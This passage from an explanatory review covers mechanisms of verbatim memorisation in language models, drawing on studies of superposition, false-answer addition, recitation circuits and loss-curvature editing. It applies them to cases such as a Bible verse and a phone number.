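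The analogy with language models has limits. The network reproduces a whole input at once instead of predicting a sequence. Its examples are random, so the repeated one has almost nothing in common with the others, whereas a Bible verse shares its words and grammar with much other text. A large model may also be able to store a repeated passage without losing a general feature. It is easy to see which direction belongs to the repeated example when there are only two dimensions, but in a real model, researchers would have to distinguish that direction from an unusual combination of ordinary features.

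### Which solution generalises?

One participant in the exchange questioned whether storing examples was less general than storing features. Two hypotheses fit a small training set equally well. The first is that the data come from 10,000 features, and the second is that they come from *T* features that each occur in one example. When *T* is much smaller than 10,000, the second hypothesis is simpler. Nothing in the data indicates that the researchers used the first one to generate them, so preferring it requires a judgement about which kinds of explanation are more plausible.

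A network that stores examples separately can't use what it learns from one example to predict another, which looks like a failure to generalise. One possible reply is that when there are few examples, they share almost no features, so a network that stores features can't transfer much between them either.

Olah answered that the features do generalise in this experiment, because only the solution based on them beats chance on new data. He accepted that storing examples is a reasonable hypothesis given only a small dataset, and that other sources could produce similar small datasets but different new examples. Whether the experiment is a good guide to language therefore depends on one's assumptions about natural text.

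The objection shows that we still have to choose a distribution of new data, even when we know the mechanism. If new data kept repeating the same few examples, a network that had stored them would predict the new data very well. We call the stored examples memorisation because we know that the new data come from the 10,000 features. The verse does recur in new text, so a direction devoted to it might be both a stored string and a general feature.

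### A feature for one exact run of tokens

For text, Olah imagined a feature that activates when the last *N* tokens match one particular sequence and then predicts the next token. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions, could let the same feature help predict the tokens after that. After "In the beginning God created the", for example, the feature would predict "heaven" and might also help predict "and the earth".

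*MeMo* (2025) shows how to build something like this deliberately. It represents each sequence of a fixed length as a vector *s*<sub>i</sub> and the token that follows it as a vector *y*<sub>i</sub>, then stores all the pairs in one matrix:

$$C=\sum_i s_i\,y_i^{T}$$

The matrix stores the sequences in superposition, using vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for one stored sequence therefore gives approximately the right next token, because the sequence-token pairs stored for other sequences contribute little.

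If a sequence occurs a thousand times with the same next token, the sum contains that pair a thousand times, so the matrix also stores how common the pair is. A mechanism that matches exact strings can therefore store frequency, which the commenter regarded as a real property of the distribution. A definition based on exact matching would still count a verse as memorised, however common it was. Without a minimum length, it would also count as memorised the rule that "as" often follows "as well".

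Sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into a small number of features from a long list, provide some indirect evidence about whether trained models have features for particular *n*-grams. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that they reconstruct the activity for common *n*-grams more accurately than for rare ones, and with fewer features. That would make sense if common *n*-grams had their own features. But the autoencoders also see common *n*-grams more often during their own training, so the features may reflect that training rather than how the model stores text.

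### Whether stored answers reuse general mechanisms

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used wrong answers as the items to be memorised, because a network can't produce them by following a rule. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions and gave 5% of them false answers. Early in training, the network predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It switched to the false answers only later.

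In about half of the cases where the network had memorised a false answer, the researchers could still read the correct digit from its activity just before the last layer. The false digit replaced it in the last layer. One neuron was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564, and for this sum the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The network had stored the false answers as small exceptions to a general pattern, not in a separate lookup table. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, most of the memorised answers disappeared and the network still added correctly.

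A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" The network didn't need to work out who the mentor was to give a memorised false answer. But removing information about the mentor from its activity also made the false answers less likely, so the network was using part of its reasoning to retrieve them.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a clearer separation between memorisation and generalisation. They trained transformers on a limited number of Markov chains, which are random sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. The number of chains affected whether a transformer memorised them or learned a general method, and the transformers developed distinct subcircuits for different strategies.

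The two findings may differ because the tasks differ. A false sum is an exception to a rule that the network uses for almost every other sum, so adjusting the rule slightly is an efficient way to store it. When a chain is familiar, the network can recognise it instead of working out probabilities as it would for an unfamiliar one. A verse probably involves both processes, since grammar makes some of its words likely but doesn't determine the exact wording.

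### When models memorise

In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on mixed datasets. The models memorised different parts of the data in separate bursts, in a consistent order, whereas memorisation would rise steadily with exposure if models simply accumulated text. The researchers think each part has its own patterns and that models learn some patterns before others. Easy patterns tended to help with new data, while complex ones did not. On data with few or no patterns, larger models sometimes began memorising later than smaller ones.

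Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tracked how models learned an artificial language with six categories of ten tokens each. Encoding a six-token sentence takes about 35.4 bits if every token is equally likely, and 20.9 bits for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly but stored no sentences. Early in training, the number of bits needed for both familiar and new sentences fell towards 20.9. In larger models, the number for familiar sentences later fell below that level, while the number for new ones rose.

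In a related experiment, the team tested artificial tokens made by interpolating between the model's representations of two categories. For a time, the model treated these tokens according to which category they were closer to. After much more training, the largest model gave sensible predictions only near the tokens it had seen. This change was gradual and took tens of thousands of updates or more on a small dataset, so the effect may be much weaker in a large model that makes one pass through its data.

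Researchers can't yet use these findings to predict which strings a large model will memorise. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) calls this an open problem and cites evidence that models are most receptive 10–20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity earlier.

### Looking for the circuits that recite text

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for the connections that control recitation in the smallest GPT-Neo model. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly, then shortened each prompt until the model's output no longer matched the original. At that point, one more token would lead the model to recite. They then replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from another prompt to estimate which connections mattered.

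A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, affected whether the model started reciting. Interfering with it also stopped recitation that was already under way, cutting the share of correct next tokens from 97% to about 13%. Another circuit, with 14 connections, was enough to control whether recitation continued, but had much less influence on whether it started.

The 14 connections in the circuit may only pass on which token came last, which the model needs for any prediction. The two prompts in this test differed only in that token. In one example, the prompt ending in "field" led to "hockey", while the one ending in "politician" led to "who". The researchers doubt that such a small circuit is the whole mechanism. The circuits also worked poorly when the team replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from a carefully matched prompt.

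Interfering with the circuits also stopped the model from reciting program code and other web text, but using them to make it recite worked less well outside Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that a compact trigger starts the recitation while the text is spread throughout the model. If so, finding the trigger wouldn't show where the text is stored.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories of recitation, reconstruction and recollection matched different mechanisms in Pythia. They trained a separate network to identify the category from Pythia's attention weights, which describe how much the model draws on each earlier token. The network scored only 64.7% on its worst category, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

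The researchers got a much better result with three groups, where the lowest score was 89.0%. The groups were "guess", for text that follows a simple pattern or repeats much of the prompt, "recall", for all other memorised text, and a third for text the model hasn't memorised. Guessing involved lower layers more, while recall depended on links between neighbouring tokens in upper layers. Text with few copies did not form a distinct group, and the researchers suspect that many apparent cases of memorisation from a few copies involve near-duplicates or templates.

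The classifier's score is evidence that recalling and guessing are different processes, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers defined "guess" partly by repetition, and a repeated phrase produces a recognisable pattern in the attention weights. The classifier could therefore identify many guesses from the form of the text. Its low rate of mistaking recalled text for non-memorised text, only about 4%, is more informative, since neither group has to contain such repetition.

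### Separating recitation from reasoning in the weights

The most direct attempt to separate memorisation from generalisation in a large model is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. If only one memorised text depends on a direction, changing the weights along it greatly raises the loss on that text but hardly affects the loss on others. Average curvature over many texts is therefore low in that direction, and high in directions that many texts depend on.

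The researchers estimated these averages for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers, keeping the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.26 bits per token, and some of its abilities changed much more than others.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
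| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model recited almost all of the test passages exactly. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. The quotations were not necessarily more resistant to the edit, because the model had to produce only their last 8 tokens, compared with 48 for the other passages. If errors were equally likely at every token, the model would have got about 80% of tokens right in the quotations and 93% in the other passages.

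A rival method, which learns to suppress chosen passages, left 60% of the quotations intact. The curvature method did much better without using the quotations, so the weights seem to store recited texts in some common way. But the separation between memorised and other text was a matter of degree. At one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions only about 23% more strongly than other text did.

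The loss of arithmetic also shows that these directions contain more than stored text. In one problem, the edited model did all the working correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to make 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised arithmetic problems or needed specialised directions for precise calculation. They also expect that further training could bring back some of the suppressed text.

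Accuracy changed little on common kinds of fact, such as countries' largest cities, but fell by 78% on a rarer kind, companies' chief executives. One explanation for the contrast with quotations is that people state a common fact in many different ways, which may lead a model to store it in directions that many texts use. A famous quotation repeats the same words each time, so its copies may not have this effect. The study didn't test this explanation or measure how often each quotation occurred.

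### What the mechanism implies for the five strings

If a model recites the opening verse of Genesis using a feature that matches the verse's exact words, it has memorised the verse, no matter how many people quote it. The results for historical quotations make this kind of storage plausible, but they don't identify one feature for each quotation.

The network would probably store the watch spam using the same kind of mechanism as the verse. In Jermyn's experiment, the repeated example displaced a general feature whatever the reason for the repetition. Storing the verse could therefore displace as many general features as storing the spam, although the verse is more likely to be useful.

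A private phone number should be the easiest string to classify if researchers can find where the model stores it, but finding it may be difficult. The model might store the number as small changes to features it uses for many other purposes, as the addition network did with false answers. A search for one dedicated feature would then miss it. In Jermyn's experiment, an example that appeared two or three times didn't get its own direction, so a number that occurs once may leave very little to find.

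When a model recites the numbers from 1 to 1000, the output doesn't show whether it is counting or recalling a stored copy, but the mechanism could. Researchers could identify the circuit the model uses to continue an unfamiliar list, such as one starting at 48,213, and then disable it. If the model could no longer recite the common list, it had been counting. If it still could, it probably had a stored copy or another method. Dentan and colleagues' "guess" category doesn't settle the question, because it includes number sequences by definition. The model may also count and recall at the same time, as the addition network did when it computed the correct sum while giving a memorised answer.

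A model would use more than one mechanism to reproduce the rental agreement. It could produce the standard clauses from features it uses for thousands of agreements, and would need to have stored only the tenant's details from this one. Many of the Wikipedia passages that Lasy and colleagues used similarly put one athlete's details into a standard biography, so a circuit that seems to reproduce a passage from memory may mostly be completing its template.
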